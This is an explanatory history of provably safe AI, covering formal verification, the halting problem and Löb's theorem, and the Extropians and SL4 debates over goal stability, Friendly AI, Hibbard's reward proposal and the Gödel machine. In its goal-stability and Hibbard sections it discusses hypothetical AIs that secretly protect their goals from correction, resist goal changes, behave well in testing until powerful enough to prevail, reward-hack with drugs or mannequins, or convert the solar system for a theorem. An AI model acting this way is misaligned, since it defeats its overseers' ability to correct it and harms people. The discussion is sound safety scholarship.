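# Provably safe AI: how the idea developed from the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists to guaranteed safe AI

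## What a proof of safety is, and the theorems that limit it

Provably safe AI is the idea that people can prove an artificial intelligence system safe the way mathematicians prove a theorem, with a proof that covers every case its assumptions allow, rather than relying on trials in which nothing went wrong. People have disputed since the late 1990s whether this is possible and what exactly the theorem would be about. Those who disagree about whether a proof is possible often have different theorems in mind.

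The tools for proving a system safe come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that develops specifications, proofs about programs, and software for both. A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification on every input the proof covers. A computer usually checks the proof.

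Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents every possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. Testing checks some of the curves, while a proof must cover all of them, including those nobody thought to try.

How much testing misses varies widely. SWE-bench Verified is used to measure coding AI on real software faults, each with tests that a repair must pass. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an audit that took repairs that had passed every test and searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the reference fix. The audit overturned 26.8% of them. By contrast, *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to prove functions in the core library of the Rust programming language free of certain memory errors. The campaign found no previously unknown vulnerability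 of that kind, which suggests that earlier testing had worked well, but it added a guarantee for all inputs within the scope of each proof.

### A short program and its proof

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) uses a 2,300-year-old example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The specification is that, given positive whole numbers a and b, the program stops and returns gcd(a, b).

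```
r := a
x := b
while r ≠ x:
    if r > x:  r := r − x
    else:      x := x − r
return r
```

Given 12 and 18, the program changes the pair (r, x) from (12, 18) to (12, 6) to (6, 6) and returns 6. Testing more pairs would increase confidence in the program, but no one can test them all because there are infinitely many.

The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. Here the invariant is that r and x are both positive and that gcd(r, x) = gcd(a, b). It holds at the start because r is a and x is b. Suppose it holds before some pass through the loop, and r is the larger number. The program replaces r with r − x, which is still positive. Any number that divides r and x also divides r − x, and any number that divides r − x and x also divides their sum, r. So the new pair has the same common divisors as the old pair, and therefore the same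 greatest common divisor. If x is the larger number, the same argument works with r and x swapped.

By induction the invariant holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, r equals x, and the greatest common divisor of a number with itself is that number, so r is the right answer. This shows only that the answer is right if the program stops. The program must stop, because the larger of r and x falls by at least one on every pass and can never drop below 1.

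A person can read that argument and be persuaded, but a proof checker goes further. This small trusted program confirms each step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains why such a program can exist: a formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can always settle whether a step is legitimate. Finding a proof may take years or luck, but checking one takes neither, and the user has to trust only the checker and the specification.

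Problems usually start with the specification. Given 5 and 0, Euclid's program subtracts zero from 5 forever, but the proof is still sound because it covers only positive inputs. Given a billion and 1, the program makes 999,999,999 subtractions before it returns 1. If the answer is needed within a tenth of a second to steer something, the program is useless, but the proof is still sound because the specification includes no deadline. A version of the program that also sent its inputs to a stranger would meet the same specification.

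People who verify software run into this constantly. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), where language models write specifications, one task required certain pairs of numbers to have a greatest common divisor of 1. One model instead required only that the two numbers not both be even. That condition allows 3 and 6, so a wrong program could pass verification against it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. One specification, meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates, was so incomplete that a model could satisfy it by returning an empty list. The reference specifications used to grade such work have faults too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 entries with problems in an audit of specifications written for Lean, a widely used proof checker. One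 of them, for a cipher, had the shift inverted, so it called for decryption instead of encryption.

Ordinary tests can catch errors that a proof misses. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. One routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The code still met every proof obligation, and the mistake surfaced only when tests against known answers were run at the larger sizes. A proof therefore gives more assurance than a test only about the properties stated in the specification. That is still a considerable gain if people review the specification line by line, which is feasible because it is often much shorter than the program.

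### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Even if the specification is perfect, no algorithm can determine, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No algorithm can do this for all programs.

To prove this, suppose a procedure H reads the text of any program, always finishes, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We could then write a program g that runs H on g's own text (programmers have standard ways to give a program access to its text) and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs "halts", g loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", g stops. Whatever H outputs about g is false, so H cannot exist.

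If g is built from a real procedure that always finishes but is sometimes wrong, anyone can find out what g does by running the procedure on g and expecting the opposite of its answer. The argument shows that each candidate for H fails on some program, and that the program is different for each candidate. It does not produce a single program whose behaviour nobody can know.

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. For example, if a procedure R could always determine whether a program returns the square of its input, it could also be used to determine whether any program P halts. One would write a new program that first runs P and then returns the square of its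 own input. The new program computes squares if P halts and returns nothing if P does not, so applying R to its text would solve the halting problem for P, which no algorithm can do for every P.

Three conditions in the theorem matter here. First, it covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. You can decide whether a program's text contains an "if" by reading it, and whether the program stops within a thousand steps on the input 0 by running it for a thousand steps, but neither property depends on input-output behaviour alone. Second, the theorem rules out only a procedure that always finishes with a correct yes or no. Third, that procedure must work for all programs, the condition people most often forget.

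### Every program, and this program

The proof above shows that Euclid's program halts. The halting problem did not prevent this, because the proof concerned one program whose author had a reason to think it would stop. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, makes the same point against an attempt to derive the impossibility of safe AI from Rice's theorem. It notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

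One can even automate much of the work, provided the automaton may decline to answer. Consider programs that take no input and involve no chance, and call the complete state of the machine at one moment (its place in the program and everything in its memory) a configuration. Mark some configurations as forbidden. A checker runs the program for at most a thousand steps, records each configuration, and follows four rules:

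- If the program enters a forbidden configuration, output "unsafe".
- If it stops without having entered one, output "safe".
- If it returns to a configuration it has been in before, output "safe". The next step depends only on the current configuration, so the program will go round the same harmless circle forever.
- If a thousand steps pass and none of this has happened, output "unknown".

This checker always finishes and is never wrong. The diagonal trick can be applied to it with a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, enters a forbidden configuration if the output is "safe", and otherwise stops. The output "safe" would be false because the program would then enter the forbidden configuration, and "unsafe" would be false because the program would then stop without entering it. The checker must therefore output "unknown", and the program stops. The effect of the theorem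 here is that the checker fails to recognise one safe program as safe.

The third rule comes from *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of such programs with the outputs HALT, NONHALT and UNKNOWN. A checker that always outputs UNKNOWN would also never be wrong, so a checker's usefulness depends on how seldom it gives that answer. Cousot notes that some false alarms are inevitable in any fully automatic method that misses no error. In practice, the limits are less severe than the theorems might suggest. Moshe Vardi, then editor of Communications of the ACM, argued in 2011 that most real programs that terminate do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think up deep ones.

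Even programs that nobody designed can sometimes be proved to halt or to run forever. A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a tape of symbols and a small table of rules, one group of rules for each "state". *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest any five-state machine with two symbols can run on a blank tape and still halt is 47,176,870 steps. The proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. No method can do this for every Turing machine, so the team wrote many partial ones. Nearly all of these look for an invariant, which is a set of configurations that includes every one the machine visits, that no step leads out of, and that contains no halting configuration. The methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating loop only after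 more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

Persistence may not always be enough. The same collaboration had already found six-state machines whose halting it believed to be a hard mathematical problem. But an engineer has a much easier task than someone who must analyze every machine they are given, because the engineer chooses the program, can write it around an invariant from the start, and can discard any design for which the checker returns "unknown".

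### What a formal system can prove about itself

A further limit comes from the formal system in which a proof is carried out, and it can apply even to a single program. Let T be such a system, with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic to encode formulas and proofs as numbers. The notation T ⊢ A means that T proves A. Because of the encoding, T has a formula, written □A, that expresses "T proves A" in T's own language. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the formula ¬□⊥ expresses this.

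Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, then T does not prove its own consistency.

> If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

The theorem concerns derivability in T itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, though readers tend to take more from it. Another system may well prove that T is consistent, and mathematicians may have conclusive grounds for thinking so. A proof in T of its own consistency would not be worth much anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent, as the university lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out.

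Löb's theorem: if T proves that A follows from the provability of A, then T already proves A.

> If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

This is odder than it looks. One would expect a sensible system to endorse "if T proves A, then A is true" for every A whatever. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can do so only for statements it can prove anyway, where the endorsement adds nothing. (The theorem matters to AI because of what it implies for an agent that must trust a successor with the same proof system.)

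The derivation uses three facts about □. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A, since T can verify a given proof. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), since one can join two proofs together. And T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T. The lecture notes then argue as follows, here in shortened form:

1. A standard construction supplies a sentence S for which T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A). In effect S amounts to "if S is provable, then A".
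2. From the left-to-right half of this, the first two facts yield T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □A).
3. The third fact supplies □□S whenever □S holds, so T ⊢ □S → □A.
4. By assumption T ⊢ □A → A, so T ⊢ □S → A.
5. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T ⊢ S, and by the first fact T ⊢ □S.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give T ⊢ A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of T. If T proves this formula, Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

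This limit applies to specific programs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, even though ZF is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A stronger system could prove it, but a sceptic would then ask why anyone should trust the stronger system.

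Such cases are easy to confuse with problems that are merely hard. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. As of 2025, nobody knew whether it halts. But a proof of the hypothesis would show that the machine runs forever, and no known theorem rules out such a proof in ZF.

### The program, the goals and the world

Every proof discussed so far is about a program. Programs are the easier case because the definition of the programming language fixes what each instruction does, so a claim such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" is already mathematical. Someone who wants a proof that an AI system is safe may also want a theorem about the AI's goals or about events in the physical world, and a proof about the program does not by itself provide either.

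A proof about a system's goals first needs a definition of those goals. If the designers wrote the goal into the program as an explicit formula, someone might prove as an invariant that every later version of the system contains the same formula. This would prove that the goal stays the same, but not that it was a good one. If the formula leaves out something the designers cared about, every later version will leave it out too. If the program contains no such formula, the prover must first define the system's goal, and people can dispute that definition in a way that they cannot dispute the definition of a common divisor.

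A theorem about the physical world, such as one stating that nobody comes to harm, needs a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, and it holds only as far as that description is accurate. If Euclid's program runs on a chip that subtracts wrongly, it returns wrong answers even though its proof is still valid. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) reports that incomplete requirements were the most common discrepancy found in verifying industrial controllers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Sometimes the requirements did not cover what should happen if the hardware failed.

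The description of the world can fall short even when that world consists only of other computers. In 2017 researchers published the KRACK attacks on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents a later formal model of the protocol, the first with enough detail to detect those attacks, and uses it to argue that the patched version meets its security guarantees. The model had to include the protocol's handshakes, its sleep mode and the ways they interact, because a proof about a simpler WPA2 would not have applied to the protocol in use.

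## Goal stability on the Extropians and SL4 lists, 1998 to 2003

The argument about provable safety grew out of an earlier argument, on two email lists, about whether an AI would keep its goals. The older list, Extropians, belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation of people who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Max More, the institute's president, recalled that the list began in 1991 or 1992. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described its favourite topics as spectacular technology, futuristic science, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. Members complained that nobody on the list discussed what to do now or had the money to do it.

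Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was announcing a smaller list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. The list's topics did not include safety, and under its rules, anyone who wanted to debate whether a future was desirable had to return to the Extropians list to do so.

Safety became a main subject on Yudkowsky's next list, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling level of ideas about future technology. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Yudkowsky worked at SIAI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a participant's memoir, *my recollection of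 how this all got started*, the big names of the time included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. The participant is unsure who was on which list, but recalls that an important topic was whether general AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous.

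Many people on these lists expected AI to rewrite itself. A program that was good at programming could improve its own code, become better at programming, and improve its code again. Yudkowsky called a system designed for this a seed AI. He thought it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours, since it could also add hardware and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Goertzel expected an AI to grow slowly and work within a human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote on Extropians that he hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him that designers should prepare for rapid improvement anyway.

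If the list members were right about self-modification, inspecting the first version of an AI would not be enough, because earlier versions would create the later ones. The AI would also need goal stability, meaning that it keeps the same goals while it learns or modifies itself.

### Goals that last and goals that can be corrected

In 1998 an Extropians member called Samael asked another, Billy Brown, what goals he was giving his AI. Samael wrote that an AI would not want anything unless someone gave it a goal or it gained one through sloppy programming. Brown answered that the design was Yudkowsky's, and that the system would create its own goals from its understanding of the world. The programmers would put in a fair number of initial assumptions, but the system would then evolve on its own and could discard any it concluded were false.

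That is reasonable for assumptions about facts. A program that starts with a wrong belief about chemistry ought to be able to drop it. But "do not harm people" is not a prediction that an experiment could refute, and Brown offered no rule for which starting assumptions the system might throw out. A system that can reason its way into goals may also reason its way out of the ones its builders cared about. (Fixed goals had critics too: John Clark argued in 1999 that a mind with them could get caught in an infinite loop.)

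By September 2000 Yudkowsky was using the term Friendly AI for an advanced AI designed to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it changes itself. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) put two questions to the Extropians list. One was whether an AI's superintelligent successor might end up giving priority to chess and programming over Friendliness. He imagined an AI for which everything it does, from playing chess to rewriting its code, serves the single final goal of Friendliness. Because the best chess move is the same for a friendly player and a hostile one, the system would learn a great deal about chess and programming but almost nothing about Friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle".

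His other question was how to correct a goal system that has a mistake in it. The programmers may have simplified the goal because an early AI could not understand the full version, or they may have changed their minds. But changing an AI's goals interferes with its current goals, so why would it let them? As a bonus problem, he asked how anyone would notice if an AI had worked out that it must secretly protect its original goals.

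A goal rigid enough to survive everything would resolve the first worry but make the second worse. Yudkowsky held back his own solutions to see what others would propose. He wanted answers that were fundamental features of the architecture or the programming method rather than ad hoc patches, but he did not ask for a proof.

### Why a Friendly AI would stay Friendly

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave his answers at nearly the length of a book. They rest on a distinction between supergoals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. (In this vocabulary a system "wants" an outcome if it picks the actions that it predicts will bring the outcome about.)

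In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences then loses value and A falls to 19, E falls to 0.83 × (19 − 8.94), or 8.35. E never has any value of its own. In the design he recommended, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and self-improvement, curiosity and chess get all their value from it in this way.

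This answers the question about chess, because a subgoal in such a system is just a belief about what leads to what, and learning more about chess does not make chess more desirable. Yudkowsky did worry about habits. His example was a programmer who asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, then asks at 7:13 and gets the answer "six-thirteen". He proposed that the system record where each shortcut came from, so that it could drop the shortcut once the reason for it no longer applied. He conceded that a habit affecting decisions about the goal system itself could cause a catastrophic failure.

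The argument for goal stability relies on the same mechanism. Suppose a Friendly AI considers a change that would add an unFriendly goal. It predicts that the change would lead to unFriendly actions, because its later actions will follow from its later goals. It has to evaluate that outcome by its current goals, and by those goals the outcome is bad, so it rejects the change even without a rule forbidding it.

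This reasoning applies whether or not the goal is a good one. Yudkowsky noted that most goal systems would favour a future containing a capable agent with the same goals, because such an agent would keep working towards them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI whose supergoal is to shut itself down, or one with a goal that cannot be undone once achieved. But an AI with a mistaken goal usually has the same reason to protect it as a Friendly AI has to stay Friendly, which is the difficulty in his second question from 2000.

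For this reason he listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the tendencies that designers should avoid. He wanted the AI instead to treat the goal its programmers had written as evidence about the right goal. The AI would read a line of code stating a supergoal as information that a certain programmer thought that supergoal correct. If the programmer later changed the line, the AI would have better information about the goal it had been seeking all along, and no reason to resist. On this view, the kind of invariant that worked for Euclid's program, in which every later version contains the same goal formula, would preserve the wrong thing (list members discussed invariants in 2004 and 2005). The AI needs to keep its disposition to look for the right goal and to count its programmers' statements as evidence. If the programmers get that disposition wrong, the AI may have no reason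 to listen when they try to fix it. Yudkowsky accepted that some of this was circular, since the goal system has to judge its own parts.

He proposed a rule against concealing anything from the programmers, to address the case of an AI that hides its goals. He argued that a young AI should accept the rule because a future version of itself that thought concealment justified would be more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good exception. A Friendly AI should therefore help build safeguards that its later self could not defeat. One was a "flight recorder", which would save a readable version of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI could not alter, so that a plan to hide something would be recorded before the AI carried it out. The recorder has to be in place early, because an AI that has already gone wrong may not care about the rule, and it depends on the readable version being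 accurate.

Yudkowsky distrusted restrictions that an AI had no reason of its own to keep. He argued that if someone replaced a seed AI's fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI would put a fast one back as soon as it noticed, because speed serves its goals. It would likewise remove any restriction that did not serve them. He criticised traditional proposals for relying on goal systems "knowably constrained never to enter certain states", which is close to what formal verification offers. In 2001 he thought this approach hopeless for a self-modifying mind, because its thoughts could not be programmed the way code could.

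Yudkowsky also did not assume that anyone would be certain of success. A table in *Creating Friendly AI* separates the assumptions a cautious designer may rely on from those to avoid, which include the assumption that people could definitely know an AI to be Friendly. Elsewhere, he guessed that there was probably a theorem about subgoals, but remarked that he usually distrusted mathematics.

### The subgoal stomp

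In April 2001 John Marlow posted a joke to the Extropians list in which HAL, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, proposes eliminating carbon-based bipeds to solve the African AIDS epidemic and the troubles in the Middle East. HAL presents the plan on a big screen at a press conference, where it also promises eternal peace and an end to disease.

In a reply of 30 April, Yudkowsky (2001) called this "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal" and referred Marlow to the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. In that scenario, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had raised a similar case the year before. In his version, an AI working on the Goldbach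 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, wiped people out so that they could not interfere. Yudkowsky wrote on Extropians that Minsky had not got very far.

Marlow explained the joke's serious point, that some problems will last as long as there are people. Yudkowsky told him to follow the links. He wrote that the failure was not plausible "for the class of architectures described in 'Friendly AI'" (quoted in Marlow, 2001).

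The longer version of his answer, in *Creating Friendly AI*, distinguishes two ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, the AI has the right supergoal, to help people, but does not look far enough ahead. Asked for a proof, it starts dismantling planets without working out how this will affect the person who asked. Yudkowsky thought simple checks would catch most such errors. An AI could, for example, add up how many grams of matter an action would affect and think longer about actions that affect a lot. He also argued that any AI able to convert the solar system could predict that this kills people, and that if AIs were prone to such mistakes, programmers would first see many small ones in the laboratory.

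In the other case, the programmers have made the proof itself the supergoal. Killing everyone is not a mistake by the AI's own standard, because its goals don't mention people. Yudkowsky blamed this on the programmers' "sheer gibbering stupidity". They want the proof for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill six billion people, but they have left both facts out of the goal.

Yudkowsky's reply is sound for the architecture he described, provided that the supergoal covers what people care about and the AI's predictions are good enough. Then destroying the solar system to prove a theorem gets a very low score as soon as the AI works out the consequences. The reply does not extend to systems that learn to value subgoals for their own sake, because they can keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops serving the supergoal. Yudkowsky also expected that converting the solar system would be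 desirable to an AI with almost any goal that more matter or computing power would help achieve, unless something in the goal counted against it.

Marlow's joke does not quite fit the label either. If HAL's supergoals are to end war and disease, then eliminating people achieves both, and no subgoal has stomped on a supergoal. The fault is in the specification, as with the sorting specification that a program could meet by returning an empty list. Yudkowsky's design would prevent the disaster in Marlow's joke only if the designers, or the AI learning from them, had got the supergoal right.

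### Hibbard and the tiny mannequins

Two years later Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the design on this point. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute's recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions. He also argued that the institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to analyse what human minds have in common, which only a superintelligence could do. Until then, the AI would have to learn under values chosen by its programmers or, in practice, by their employers.

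Hibbard wanted to start from something a machine could measure. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to favour those that bring it reward. He proposed to reward an AI for human happiness, which it would recognise in faces, voices and body language. In a message of 26 May 2003, he argued that a word like "friendliness" means nothing to a machine until the machine has connected it to experience, and that the machine needs values to guide the learning that makes the connection. He concluded that its first values cannot be verbal. He also thought that rewarding happiness would let the AI's values develop as human values did.

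Yudkowsky replied that drugs would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight with them. His reassurance about small mistakes in the laboratory does not help here, because it applies to an AI that predicts badly. An AI that predicts well but has the wrong goal may behave well throughout testing, and it would also have the usual reason to keep its goal.

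Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex that had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent system, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He noted that babies begin by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and grow up to love their mothers. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any definition concrete enough to use, and that vague definitions let designers interpret them however they liked.

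Hibbard later sharpened the point in *Reply to AIRisk*, by which time the example had changed from mannequins to tiny smiley faces. He argued that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* quotes a similar objection, in which Hibbard insisted that a recogniser better than any human would not be fooled.

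But the AI could know that a mannequin is not a person and still make mannequins, if its reward counts them as happy. Whether it does depends on how the recogniser treats objects unlike anything in its training, and examples of happy and unhappy people do not settle that. Hibbard turns down the doll because he cares about his wife, and he listens to her voice to know how she is. The AI as first specified is rewarded for the voice itself. His best reply is that the AI would learn to care about the person rather than just the signs of happiness, as children do. That is a claim about how a particular learner develops, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a system to test it on.

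Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken but now called it moot. Modifying people in this way is similar to drugging them, which Yudkowsky had mentioned along with the mannequins.

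They also disagreed about the role of government. Hibbard expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued military power, whatever the researchers intended. He favored regulation because he thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. Designers would have to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe, as builders of nuclear plants do. Projects that refused would have to hide their computers and staff, while those that complied might get state funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He did not want rules yet, because he thought machines with real intelligence were decades away.

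Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in accidents. In his reply of 10 May 2003, he wrote that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who did not would destroy themselves along with everyone else. He denied that officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. In a message of 29 May 2003, he added that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". He challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard replied the same day that his case rested on how likely disaster was without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate. He then drafted a rule at SIAI's request.

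Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how quickly the Singularity would follow the first intelligent machines. Hibbard took up the point and said he expected years or decades, which would give the public time to react and inspectors time to learn. If the change took weeks, no agency would be ready. But even with decades to prepare, inspectors would have to be able to recognise a safe design, and here Hibbard's analogy with nuclear plants is weak, because engineers could say what a safe reactor was, while nobody on either list could yet define a Friendly AI in terms that an outsider could check.

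### What the arguments took for granted

The argument that a Friendly AI would stay Friendly depends on the AI having an identifiable supergoal, from which its other goals derive their value. Yudkowsky drew such systems as boxes joined by arrows, but he warned that a box labelled "Goal B" might stand for a complex of memories and experiences, and that his diagrams resembled an AI's thoughts only as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. A proof that the AI would stay Friendly would have to define what each box represented. If an AI has many drives and no single supergoal, it is unclear which drive would evaluate a proposed change to the others.

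Yudkowsky's default scenario also had a single seed AI reaching overwhelming power before any other. He listed this in a table as one of the easier assumptions, and recommended planning for many AIs with different goals, one of which could do severe damage. An AI's reason to preserve its own goals does not protect against another AI with different goals. He thought letting a population of AIs evolve would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

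Finally, the designers had to understand what they were building. *Creating Friendly AI* relies on the AI to correct any fundamental philosophical errors its programmers make, but the AI can do so only if they have correctly built the part that makes the corrections. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves. He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He called his own theory "confessedly incomplete" and was alarmed that he did not yet have the full specification.

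## Proof becomes the standard for self-modifying AI, 2003 to 2012

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to make a self-modifying mind safe by proving that it would never enter certain states. By 2005 he wanted a proof that covered every later version of the AI. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes what changed his mind. Late in 2002 he had looked back at the AI designs he proposed in 1997 and concluded that building them would have been fatal. He decided that someone that ignorant could have saved himself only by following the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

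Meanwhile an academic researcher had designed a program that may not change itself until it has proved that the change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel because it reasons about its own code, much as Gödel's formulas refer to themselves.

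The machine runs for T steps, exchanging signals with its surroundings, and some of the signals it receives count as rewards. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is typically the total reward it can expect from the current step t to the end of its life:

> u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here, s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by probability.

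The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the surroundings and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that the designer has written into the program, which describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory;
- the initial program itself (this is not circular, since a program can contain a description of its own text);
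- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1;
- whatever the designer knows about how the surroundings respond;
- the utility function;
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
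2. Along with a proof, such a program can write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that switching to the replacement at a certain time yields higher utility than continuing with the current code.
4. If it does, and that time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher.

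The target theorem states that switching to the new code now is better than waiting. The machine has to prove this because, if it keeps its current code, it also keeps searching and might find a better replacement later. Schmidhuber calls a change that passes this test globally optimal. The utility also counts everything that happens after the switch, including later rewrites, so the machine cannot justify a change that helps at first but leads to a ruinous rewrite later.

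Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. A consistent system with a false axiom about its hardware or environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a Friendly AI would stay Friendly, except that the Gödel machine proves the consequences of a change, while Yudkowsky's AI predicted them. The proof requirement works just as well for a bad goal. Schmidhuber wanted optimal problem solving, and safety is not part of his theorem. In one of his examples, the machine's task is to settle Goldbach's conjecture as quickly as possible, much like the task in the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. In another, a machine with a hundred-year life proves that it should spend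 ten of those years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A machine whose utility function covers only the conjecture would have no reason to leave those resources for anyone else.

No one built a practical Gödel machine, partly because searching for proofs takes so long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the computing time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is twenty instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running the program alone. In the theory, this slowdown counts as a constant factor. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that justifies the change.

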